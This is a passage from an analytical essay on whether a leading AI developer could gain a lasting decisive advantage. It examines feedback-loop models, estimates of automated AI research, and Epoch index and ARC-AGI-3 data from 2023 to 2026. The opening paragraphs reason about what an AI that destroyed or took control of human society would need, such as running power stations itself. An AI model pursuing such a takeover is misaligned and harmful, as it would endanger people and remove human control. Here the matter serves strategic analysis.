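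Sotala bases the claim that attackers have an advantage partly on the work of Bruce Schneier, a security expert, who notes that attackers usually benefit from new technology first. But Schneier also observes that society mostly wins, because attackers can't do enough damage to destroy it. An AI that destroyed human society would then have to survive without it. If the AI depended on power stations run by people, it would first need to be able to run or replace those stations itself. An AI that valued the lives of existing people would need even greater abilities, because it would have to take control without killing many of them.

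These further requirements give rivals time. A follower three months behind on the same path may reach the same threshold too late if the leader can attack and take control within days. But if the leader's AI first needs a year to build its own power stations and factories, the follower will have had the same ability to attack for nine months by the time the leader is ready.

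## When research, deployment and revenue widen a lead

A leader can keep growing faster than its rivals only if it has a lasting source of extra speed. Three feedback loops could provide one. Better AI can do more of the research that goes into the next system. A widely used product gives its developer data and experience, which help improve the product and attract more users. Revenue pays for computers, which let a developer train better systems and serve more customers.

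None of these loops requires a jump. They also run at every large developer, which limits how much they favour the leader. If AI speeds up research equally for any project that reaches a given level, the clock-time lead stays the same. Deployment and revenue can work differently, because projects compete for customers and chips. By the time a second project reaches a given level, the leader may have already signed the best customers and bought the chips. The second project then improves more slowly from that level than the leader did, and the clock-time lead grows.

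### A model of the three loops

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, combines the three loops in one model with a leader and a follower, each a country or group of countries. Sytsma says the leader has a decisive economic advantage when feedback between AI capability, deployment and investment makes its lead widen by itself. This is weaker than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, since it doesn't imply that the leader can force anyone to do anything.

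The model tracks the gap in the quality of the two sides' AI, *x*, and the gap in how widely they use it, *z*. Both are natural logarithms of ratios. A gap of 0 means that the two sides are level, 0.7 that the leader is about twice as far along, and 1 that it is about 2.7 times as far along. While hardware is plentiful, the gaps change as follows:

d*x*/d*t* = *φ* + *λ*₁*x* + *βz*

d*z*/d*t* = *ξ* + *ρx* + *λ*₂*z*

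The terms *φ* and *ξ* represent a head start that fades. The coefficient *β* measures how much an increase in use improves the technology, and *ρ* measures how much an improvement in the technology increases use. Together, *β* and *ρ* form the deployment loop.

The coefficient *λ*₁ describes how the technology gap changes if left alone. If it is negative, the gap shrinks as ideas spread and the follower catches up. A value of −0.14, for example, halves the gap in about five years. If *λ*₁ is positive, the gap grows because the leader's better AI helps it improve faster than the follower. This is how the model represents AI that improves AI. The coefficient *λ*₂ describes the deployment gap in the same way, and Sytsma always makes it negative.

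When both are negative, the gaps still grow if

*β* × *ρ* > *λ*₁ × *λ*₂

To see why, suppose the technology gap stays at *x*. The deployment gap then settles where its gains equal its losses, at *z* = *ρx*/|*λ*₂|. At that level, deployment adds *βρx*/|*λ*₂| a year to the technology gap, while diffusion removes |*λ*₁|*x*. The technology gap grows if deployment adds more than diffusion removes, which is the condition above. A lead can therefore widen even while rivals keep copying the leader's technology, as long as the leader learns from use faster than they copy.

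The revenue loop enters through hardware. Neither side can use more AI than its chips, data centres and power supply allow. The hardware gap, *h*, follows

d*h*/d*t* = *ψ* + *μy* + *λ*₃*h*

where *ψ* is another temporary head start, *y* is the income gap, *μ* is how strongly extra income leads to extra hardware, and *λ*₃ is how fast a hardware lead fades. If hardware limits deployment and investment responds quickly to productivity, the lead grows when *β* × *μ* > *λ*₁ × (*λ*₃ + *μ*). A shortage of chips then slows the leader down, but it can also protect its position, because the leader can afford to build more capacity than the follower.

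### Two cases compared

In Sytsma's "scaling wall" case, all three gaps decay at a rate of 0.25 a year, and the feedback terms *β* and *ρ* are 0.05 and 0.1. Their product is 0.005, far below the 0.0625 it would have to exceed for the lead to widen. In the "development flywheel" case, the gaps decay at 0.2 a year, but *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9. Their product is 0.81, about 20 times the threshold of 0.04.

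The table solves the equations for a leader that starts about 1.3 times ahead in technology, deployment and hardware, with no further head start.

| Time | Scaling wall | Flywheel, limited by hardware | Flywheel, plentiful hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.3 times | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 year | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 years | 1.1 times | 2.0 times | 7.7 times |
| 5 years | 1.1 times | 2.7 times | About 3,900 times |

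The figures are the leader's technology relative to the follower's. All the cases start with the same small lead, and AI doesn't directly speed up its own improvement in any of them. With the flywheel, the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's in just over three years if hardware is plentiful, but takes about 12 and a half years if hardware is scarce.

In a third case, the "stable gap", scarce hardware affects whether the lead grows or shrinks, as well as how fast. *β* × *ρ* is 0.08, which exceeds the product of the decay rates, 0.0225, so the lead would grow without limit if the leader could deploy as much AI as it wanted. But hardware limits deployment, and only a little income goes into adding more hardware, so the lead slowly shrinks.

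### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these coefficients, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Each run covered 20 years, and the leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months before fading. Investment responded quickly to higher productivity in half of the runs and slowly in the other half. Sytsma separately counted the runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. To reach that ratio, the leader's income must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's throughout the run.

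| Head start and investment | Lead fades | Lead grows, but to less than 100 times | Lead reaches 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, fast investment | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months, slow investment | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months, fast investment | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months, slow investment | 20% | 21% | 58% |

A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how often the lead faded. This is because the head start sets only the initial size of the gap in the equations, while the coefficients determine whether it grows or shrinks. In such a model, even a very large jump fades if copying narrows the gap faster than feedback widens it, and a small lead becomes enormous if it doesn't.

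The leads in the middle column are smaller than "decisive" suggests. After 20 years, the leader's income in those runs was on average only about 30 percent higher than the follower's, though the gap was still widening.

In 96 percent of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, *λ*₁ was positive, so better AI was directly speeding up the leader's progress. Another 80 runs reached it mainly by reinvesting income in hardware, and only two through the deployment flywheel alone. Flywheels tended to hit hardware limits as deployment grew, and reinvestment then took over. A short summary essay, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to the 100-fold gap of about 10 years with self-improving AI and about 14.5 years without it.

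Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. A strong policy of denying the leader chips and slowing its construction of new hardware prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the runs without self-improving AI, but in only 12 percent of the runs with it. Limiting the leader's access to foreign markets prevented the gap in 19 percent and under 1 percent of runs, respectively. A government might try either policy, but a company that has fallen behind can't impose export controls on its rival.

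### Why the shares are not forecasts

Sytsma warns against treating the results as forecasts, so the table does not mean that a 100-fold gap is about as likely as not. The results depend on how he chose the coefficients. He drew *λ*₁ uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, and five-eighths of that range is positive. In this model a positive *λ*₁ always makes the lead grow, so more than 60 percent of the runs were bound to diverge, whatever the other coefficients were.

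The range implies that about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs had a positive *λ*₁. Of these, 1,942, or roughly 78 percent, reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 82, or about 5 percent, of the other 1,500 or so. The 5 percent figure is the relevant one for someone confident that a technology lead will shrink when left alone, and the 78 percent figure for someone confident that it will grow. The overall share of about half is an average of the two, weighted by how much of the range Sytsma chose lies below and above zero.

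The top of the range is a judgement too. Sytsma began with Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which estimates that better software doubles the efficiency of AI systems about every six months. That is growth of about 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. He then supposed that automated research makes this progress four times as fast, that only the leader has it, that half of software progress matters for the quality of AI across the economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up never diffuses to the follower:

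1.4 × (4 − 1) × 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.53

Sytsma rounded this down to 0.5. If both sides automate research at the same time, neither gains an advantage and the same calculation gives zero. If the follower automates six months later, the leader gains about 0.26, which puts it 1.3 times ahead. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral to research across the leading AI companies. The assumption that only the leader would automate is therefore hard to defend, at least among companies.

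The estimate also doesn't match how the model uses it. The calculation gives a constant difference in growth, but the model multiplies *λ*₁ by the existing gap, *x*, so the leader's advantage in speed grows with its lead. The two versions agree only when *x* is 1. Starting there, a constant advantage of 0.5 a year would put the leader about 400 times ahead after ten years, while the feedback version on its own would put it ahead by a factor with 65 digits. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the lead would end up very large but finite.

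At the other end of the range, a *λ*₁ of −0.30 halves the technology gap in about 2.3 years, so the model does not cover fast copying. Sytsma based that value on how quickly past research loses value in ordinary industries, typically about 15 percent a year. If AI developers closed half of a gap in six months, *λ*₁ would be about −1.4. With a deployment gap that decays at 0.2 a year, the product of the feedback terms would have to exceed 0.28 for the lead to grow. Mid-range values of 0.5 each give 0.25, so the lead would shrink. At the slowest copying speed, where *λ*₁ is −0.14, the same product would be almost nine times the minimum needed.

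Applying the model to companies is harder still. A country's income limits how many data centres it can build, but a company can raise money from investors or a parent company long before it earns any. Researchers change employers more easily than they change countries, and two companies may rent computers from the same supplier. The coefficients for companies therefore differ from those for blocs, probably with faster diffusion and a weaker link between past income and future hardware. The model also leaves out alliances and other countries, which might supply or join the follower.

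The model doesn't measure how long the follower would need to reach the leader's current level, and a growing technology gap doesn't by itself show that this time is increasing. But a 100-fold gap in income would usually be enough to keep a follower behind, because the leader could spend far more on hardware. Sytsma points out that if a leader had 100 times the follower's income and invested a tenth of it in hardware, it would be spending ten times the follower's entire income each year.

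### How fast automated research could go

The results depend so heavily on whether AI can speed up its own development that estimates of that loop matter more than the model's other details. As researchers find the easy improvements, each further one takes more work, so the number of researchers has to grow to keep progress steady. But if AI systems do the research, better software also provides more and better researchers. Progress then accelerates if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles software efficiency. Forethought finds that it probably does, based on how quickly software has improved and the research workforce has grown.

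The loop could slow because more AI researchers would have to share the same computers to test their ideas, and because training a new model can take months. Forethought thinks better software could ease both problems by reducing the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, but it doesn't expect the problems to disappear.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) quantifies the argument. It starts with AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. It estimates that software progress would immediately speed up by much less, between 2 and 32 times with a median of 8, because experiments still need computers. Progress then has about a 60 percent chance of accelerating further, at least at first, and it slows as software approaches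 its physical limits.

| Progress, in years at the recent rate | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | About 60% | About 40% |
| 10 years or more | About 20% | About 10% |

These figures may be too low because they are based on a supply of computers that stops growing. But they start after AI has taken over all the research, and they don't include pauses for safety checks or legal review. One of the main inputs, the speed-up from full automation, is based partly on a survey of five researchers, whose estimates for AI progress as a whole ranged from 2 to 20 times. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and doesn't put much faith in the exact numbers.

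The estimates describe one developer, but they can also be used to calculate how the gap between two developers would grow. The amount of computing power used for AI development, adjusted for better software, has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that pace, a developer with a three-month lead has 1.8 times as much adjusted computing power as its rival. If each year brought three years of progress at that pace, the same three-month lead would mean 5.6 times as much, and if each year brought ten, about 316 times as much.

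A short, steep burst is more dangerous for the follower. If the leader makes three years of progress in four months, a rival five months behind will not have begun its own burst when the leader finishes. Bostrom's comparison between the length of a takeoff and the length of a lead then applies, although the leader is three years of progress ahead and has not reached strong superintelligence.

Leads are about this long in *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). Rivals of OpenBrain, a fictional American company, are three to nine months behind it. The leading Chinese project is about six months behind, and China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power. These gaps are assumptions that set up the story, so they aren't evidence that real leads are that long.

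In the scenario's early 2026, AI assistants help OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50 percent faster, a bigger boost than its competitors get from their own assistants. If algorithms account for half of all progress, OpenBrain moves 25 percent faster overall, and its lead over a rival with no such help would grow by three months a year. But in the scenario, China could erase most of this advantage at once by stealing the model's weights, which would make Chinese research nearly 50 percent faster.

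### How strong the research loop was in 2026

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February 2026. The figures use a scale from Epoch AI, on which AI leads a task if it can complete most of the work from a general instruction while a human supervises. AI leads or collaborates closely with people in more than 90 percent of the work. Claude doesn't work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

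The rise is steep, but Anthropic measured it itself, using internal documents such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. Without comparable figures from its rivals, the index also can't show whether Anthropic gained on them or they all automated at a similar pace.

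AI's share of the work doesn't measure the speed-up either. If AI did its 26 percent instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. The remaining work soon limits the pace. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic because Claude was producing so much code.

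Direct estimates of the speed-up are uncertain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that Mythos, an Anthropic model, had quadrupled the productivity of Anthropic's employees. It guesses, with low confidence, that AI was letting them work about 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examines an Anthropic risk report from February 2026. It cautions that staff surveys on this subject rarely produce well-calibrated answers. METR also thinks that research could become much faster well before AI has fully automated it.

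An effect of this size might not yet be visible in the models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives a different account of the same period, in which Anthropic seems to have made about half a year's normal progress in two months with Mythos. If its rivals had kept to the normal pace, the company would have gained four months on them. But with only one model, a one-off improvement would look the same as the start of a faster trend.

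*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for the loop to sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computers stopped growing. A 1 percent improvement in algorithms must raise the rate of new improvements by more than 1 percent. This increase is the sum of two effects. Better algorithms change how easily researchers find new ones, and have usually made it harder. They also make AI more capable, which helps it find further improvements.

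Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop becomes self-sustaining only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. A rough calculation from engineers' reports suggests that the actual gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, that would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with the fourfold gain required. The gain per point has been rising, so the economists don't rule out that the loop will become self-sustaining soon, but they stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain.

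In September 2026, the evidence was against a research loop that could run on its own. This doesn't contradict Forethought's 60 percent chance of acceleration, which applies only after AI has taken over all of the research. A weaker loop could still lengthen a lead if the leader benefited from it more than its rivals did.

### What revenue and use can add

The other two loops may help research get past its bottlenecks. In one extension of the model by Cunningham and colleagues, higher economic output pays for more computers and more data. A project that runs short of computing power for experiments could buy more with the money its AI earns. But AI might become much better at a narrow set of research tasks without becoming much more useful to customers, and then the research loop would speed up while revenue lagged behind.

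The deployment loop has the least evidence behind it. Sytsma let *β* and *ρ* range from 0 to 1 because there are no past cases to estimate them from. His range for how fast a deployment lead fades comes from smartphones, which took four years to go from 10 to 50 percent of users. It is also unclear how much a developer learns from ordinary use that a rival couldn't learn by paying people to test its own system or by distilling the leader's system.

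In at least one recent case, earlier revenue did not keep the leader ahead. Todd reports that Anthropic's revenue has caught up with OpenAI's. Revenue may need more time to widen a lead. Sytsma cites building times of 15 months to five and a half years for data centres and two and a half to six and a half years for chip factories. A leader that spends this year's revenue on new buildings will wait more than a year for the extra computing power, and a rival that can copy its models in a few months will have done so several times by then. Renting existing computers is faster, but only if others have spare capacity and the rival doesn't rent it first.

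## What happened to leads among AI developers from 2023 to 2026

Between March 2023 and late 2026, no AI developer stayed far ahead of all the others for much more than a year, and most leads were far shorter. The clearest public record is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which by July 2026 scored 168 models released since January 2023 on a single scale.

### How the Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

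Developers test their models on different benchmarks, and a benchmark stops being useful once every strong model scores near 100 percent. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index gets around these problems by estimating how hard each test is. Epoch AI can do this because many models have taken several of the same tests, and it can then compare models that have few tests in common. Examiners use the same statistical approach to compare students who took different exams.

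The index assumes that a model with capability *C* will on average get the following score on a benchmark with difficulty *D*:

1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50 percent. The slope, *α*, measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI estimates capability, difficulty and slope together from the test results, then sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 has 150.

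The points have no natural meaning, but a gap in points can be converted into test scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a slope of 0.08 for the WeirdML benchmark and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles. If one model scores 50 percent on both, a model eight points higher on the index should score about 65 percent on WeirdML and 84 percent on ARC-AGI.

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which also proposes using it to detect sudden accelerations, such as those that automated AI research might cause. Google DeepMind funded the paper and some of its researchers helped write it, but Epoch AI runs the index independently.

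### How long leads lasted

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026, and their median time at the top was about seven weeks. The longest of these later leads were 98 days for OpenAI's o1 and 96 days for its o1-mini.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests these figures may mean that GPT-4 was an unusually large advance that took rivals a year to match, or that competition has become much fiercer since. Both could be true.

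Many of the 17 changes of leader involved tiny differences in score. Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, and at the recent pace of 14 points a year, seven weeks of progress is about two points. The 90 percent uncertainty interval for a leading model in mid-2026 was 11 or 12 points wide. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. In the scores Epoch AI published in July, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead again by 0.3 points.

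Many of the new leading models also replaced a model from the same company. The table uses Epoch AI's dates and scores but counts consecutive leading models from one company as a single lead.

| Company in the lead | Leading models | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June to September 2024 | 84 days |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | September 2024 to March 2025 | 194 days |
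| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March to April 2025 | 22 days |
| OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | April to November 2025 | 216 days |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November to December 2025 | 23 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro | December 2025 to at least June 2026 | More than 6 months |

Claude Opus 4.6 would have interrupted the last of these leads in February 2026, but on the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 0.3 points higher.

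From September 2024 to June 2026, OpenAI had the top score about 93 percent of the time. Its individual models lost the lead quickly, but usually to another OpenAI model. The seven-week median is therefore a poor estimate of how long a company keeps the lead, and an even worse estimate of how long rivals need to copy an advance.

OpenAI led for a long time, but by a small margin. In late February 2026 its best model had 155.9 points, while Anthropic's and Google's had 155.6 and 155.1. A company can release slightly better models for months without ever being far enough ahead to do much with its lead.

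The lead kept moving between companies after June. Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data, counts 12 changes of leader between GPT-4 and a later frontier of 174 points. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week apart. In *AI #195*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, Zvi reported that the two models were level on Epoch AI's index but that Astra was three points behind on Artificial Analysis's index. In *AI #197*, in early December, he described Astra as more intelligent than what came before but less useful in many ways, and he was still mostly using an older Claude model.

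### Reasoning models

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. o1-mini scored 136.6 points on the index, compared with 130 for the previous leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Epoch AI, models without such reasoning improved by about 6 points a year. At that rate, o1-mini was about ten months ahead of the trend. The full version of o1 scored 142.7 points in December, about 19 months ahead of the trend.

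The pace of progress also changed. Since September 2024, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, more than twice the rate for models without reasoning. Grace often found the same combination in her historical cases.

DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, about four months after o1-preview and less than two months after the full o1. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed on 24 February with 141.8 points, well above o1-mini and just below o1. In late March, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro became the first rival to pass o1, with 144.6 points. Counting from o1-preview, the copying time was about four months for a rival to produce a comparable reasoning model and a little over six months for one to retake the lead.

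Anthropic was level with OpenAI before the jump but could not make the same jump straight away. Its model had been at the top of the index until the day o1-mini came out, and it then needed more than five months to release a reasoning model with a similar score.

Rivals had probably learned something from OpenAI in the meantime, if only that the approach worked. Distillation may have helped DeepSeek too. But some of these projects may have been under way before September 2024, and we can't tell from a release date when work on a model began. Copying is a more plausible explanation for how rivals caught up after this jump than after the other two recent ones.

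### A simulated attack on a company network

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws on its own, but let only selected partners use it. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That looks like a jump in practical ability, although other companies' models may have found some of the flaws.

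The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours to complete. Mythos Preview set the standard on this test in April. Later that month, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported the Institute's finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also complete the attack. GPT-5.5 seemed about as capable as Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack, or slightly worse, but the Institute rated GPT-5.5 the best model in the world on individual cyber tasks.

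OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, so it matched Mythos at most about three weeks after Anthropic's announcement. That is far too little time to design, train and test a copy of such a large model. OpenAI must have been close already, perhaps because both companies had benefited from the same improvements in chips and methods. Transformer mentions a leak involving Mythos that week, but it came too late to help with GPT-5.5.

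The size of this jump is hard to express in years of earlier progress. Finishing all 32 steps is a threshold, and models that improved by one or two steps with each release would also cross it suddenly. The number of steps earlier models completed would be a better guide to the size of the jump than the first complete attack.

Ordinary customers could use OpenAI's model first, even though Anthropic had announced the capability earlier. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards meant to make it refuse dangerous requests.

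### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games that come without instructions. A player has to explore each game, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Humans can solve all of them. A model's score depends on how many of the games' levels it completes and how many actions it needs compared with a human playing for the first time.

The result also depends heavily on the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, uses a "Standard" harness to compare companies. This harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes.

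| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% |
| 9 July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Claude Opus 5 scored almost four times as much as the model that had held the record for two weeks. This jump was equal to about ten months of progress if scores had been rising in a straight line since March, but only about five weeks if they had been growing exponentially. Two earlier data points are too few to choose between these trends, so how much progress the jump represents is very uncertain.

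Astra then doubled the record after 40 days. The lead may have been larger or smaller than these figures suggest, because the models didn't run at the same settings. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports an ARC-AGI-3 result only for the model's "high" setting, not its strongest one, because the testing period was short. Astra scored 54.8 percent on "high" and 62.7 percent on "max", but one company's "high" may not use as much computation as another's.

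OpenAI argued that it had been level with Anthropic all along. It ran GPT-5.6 Sol, released two weeks before Opus 5, with two extra features, and said that it then beat Opus 5. One feature preserved the model's reasoning between moves, and the other summarised old material instead of cutting it off. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended its standard set-up as the fair way to compare models, and that the dispute was partly over whether OpenAI's model had been missing features that Anthropic's had.

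A result from outside the large companies also suggests that the harness accounted for much of the gap. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a computer program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. They did not change the models, and reported about 99 percent with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize has not verified these scores, which are for the public games, and those are easier to prepare for than the private set used for the official figures. But the scores make it likely that several companies' models already had most of the ability they needed by July.

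The 40 days are therefore a poor measure of how long copying takes. OpenAI was probably close before Opus 5 came out, and would have had little time to train a new flagship model in response. The two models did use a similar technique. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Opus 5 translating the games into algebra, and Astra invented its own compact algebraic notation. But ARC Prize had seen similar behaviour in other models, so the similarity is weak evidence that either company copied the other.

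### Has anyone matched Astra?

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra headline scores of 62.7 percent on the Standard harness and 99.9 percent on a "Provider Adapter" harness, which lets a model use the memory features its developer built for it. The same model got both scores on the same day, so the difference between them isn't progress. ARC Prize still called Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models could do.

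Rivals have come close to the higher score. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5 percent on 13 October, 41 days after Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.7 percent on 9 November, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.1 percent a day later. A week after that, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 100 percent, by which point the test could no longer show who was ahead.

It is less clear whether anyone has matched the 62.7 percent, because the combined list doesn't include the harness each model used. Claude Sonnet 5.5 appears on 28 September with 72.4 percent. If it used the Standard harness, Anthropic passed Astra in 26 days, but if it used the other harness, Sonnet 5.5 was well behind.

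Whichever harness was used, the advance spread to very few companies. By 20 November, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had models that scored above 97 percent on ARC-AGI-3. The best model on the list from any other developer, xAI's Grok 4.7, scored 10 percent. DeepSeek's best score was 5.8 percent, for a model from its smaller "Flash" line, and Meta's was 0.4 percent. Some strong models from other developers have no ARC-AGI-3 score, and a better harness might raise the scores of those that do. Even so, these results look much more like a few companies jumping ahead together than like a single winner or a broad advance.

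The same companies were much closer on an older test, ARC-AGI-1, where that DeepSeek model scored 94.5 percent, four points below GPT-6. A leading model can be far ahead on a new task and still score almost the same as a rival on an older benchmark that both have nearly mastered.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so these models show how long an advance takes to become available without the leading companies' permission. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

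Four months may be a low estimate. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes almost seven months to rise by 8 points. Comparing individual models also gives a longer lag. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro scored 150.5 in October 2025, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 151.4 in April 2026, more than six months later. The frontier rises in steps, so the estimated lag depends on which models one compares and on what date.

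Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models of all kinds have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. On cyber tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute put two leading Chinese models four to seven months behind. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it said the model was three to six months behind the leaders. The gap was larger on Epoch AI's scores, where V4 Pro was slightly below GPT-5, which had come out more than eight months earlier.

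These lags are much longer than the few weeks OpenAI needed to match Mythos on the simulated attack. A company with comparable computers and its own advanced research can match a leader quickly, while developers with fewer chips take months, so a single average copying time would not describe both groups.

When progress speeds up, a lag that stays the same in months also grows in index points. Seven months of progress was worth about 3.5 points at the old pace of 6 points a year, but it is worth about 8 points at the pace since September 2024. A Chinese developer that stayed seven months behind throughout would have ended up more than twice as far behind in points as it started. The index doesn't measure how much that difference matters in practice, because a point has no fixed economic or military value.

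### Public leads and internal leads

All of these figures depend on when models became public, but a developer can use a new model for its own research before anyone else sees it. If companies wait different lengths of time before release, the public lead differs from the internal one:

public lead = internal lead + follower's delay − leader's delay

Suppose a leader finishes a model six months before its rival does. If the leader waits four months to release its model and the rival waits one, the public lead is three months. If the leader waits eight months instead, the rival will seem to be a month ahead.

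OpenAI's o3 shows how much counting unreleased models can change the record. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but didn't release it until 16 April 2025. In between, Google took the lead with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 144.6 points. The released version of o3 scored 147.1. If the December version was equally good, Google didn't overtake OpenAI that spring, and OpenAI led from September 2024 until Gemini 3 Pro appeared in November 2025. That would be one lead of about 14 months instead of the two shorter ones in the table. But this counts an unreleased model for OpenAI and none for its rivals, and Google may have had Gemini 2.5 Pro for some time before releasing it in March.

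A developer can also announce a result before outsiders can check it. In late October 2026, Google announced that Gemini 4 Carbon led a new index from Artificial Analysis. In *AI #192*, Zvi complained that nobody could use the model yet. Google's lag is shorter if measured to the announcement than if measured to the release.

Epoch AI's July 2026 table has no score for Mythos Preview, so GPT-5.5 Pro led that spring only among the models that Epoch AI could score. According to a page of research notes, *Epoch AI*, Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, with hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. Scores from Anthropic's version are not comparable with the public ones, so they can't show how its unreleased models compare with other companies' models.

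OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time, which gives a rare view of its internal progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. One company's figures show how fast it is improving but not whether it is ahead. Outsiders could use perplexity to compare companies' models before release if every company measured it on the same text.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, which is longer than the interval between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. When leads are this short, a company can gain or lose first place because of a safety decision, even if its research moves at the same pace as a rival's.

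### How small these jumps were

None of the three jumps comes close to the takeoff of days or less that Bostrom had in mind. The reasoning models were at most about 19 months ahead of the earlier trend. Astra's 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 was about two years ahead of a straight line through the March and early July scores, and less far ahead of an exponential trend.

The smallest jump that AI Impacts would call moderate equals ten years of progress, or 140 points on the index at the current pace of 14 points a year. By Globaia's figures, the frontier rose about 52 points in total from GPT-4 to late 2026, when it stood at 174. No developer has yet gained 14 points, a tenth of a moderate jump, in a single release, and the index might not distinguish between models after a jump of 140 points.

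## What each side assumes about the speed of copying

The jumps of 2023 to 2026 were too small to show what a very large one would do, so both sides of the dispute have to rely on assumptions. Most of these concern two lengths of time. Let *C* be the copying time, and let *S* be the time the leader needs to turn the breakthrough into an advantage that rivals cannot undo. A lead can become lasting only if

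*C* > *S*

If *S* is longer than *C*, a rival will have the same capability before the leader has secured its position. The rival will also reach each further advance *C* months after the leader, so these advances help only if they shorten *S* or lengthen *C*, for example by earning the leader enough money to buy up scarce chips.

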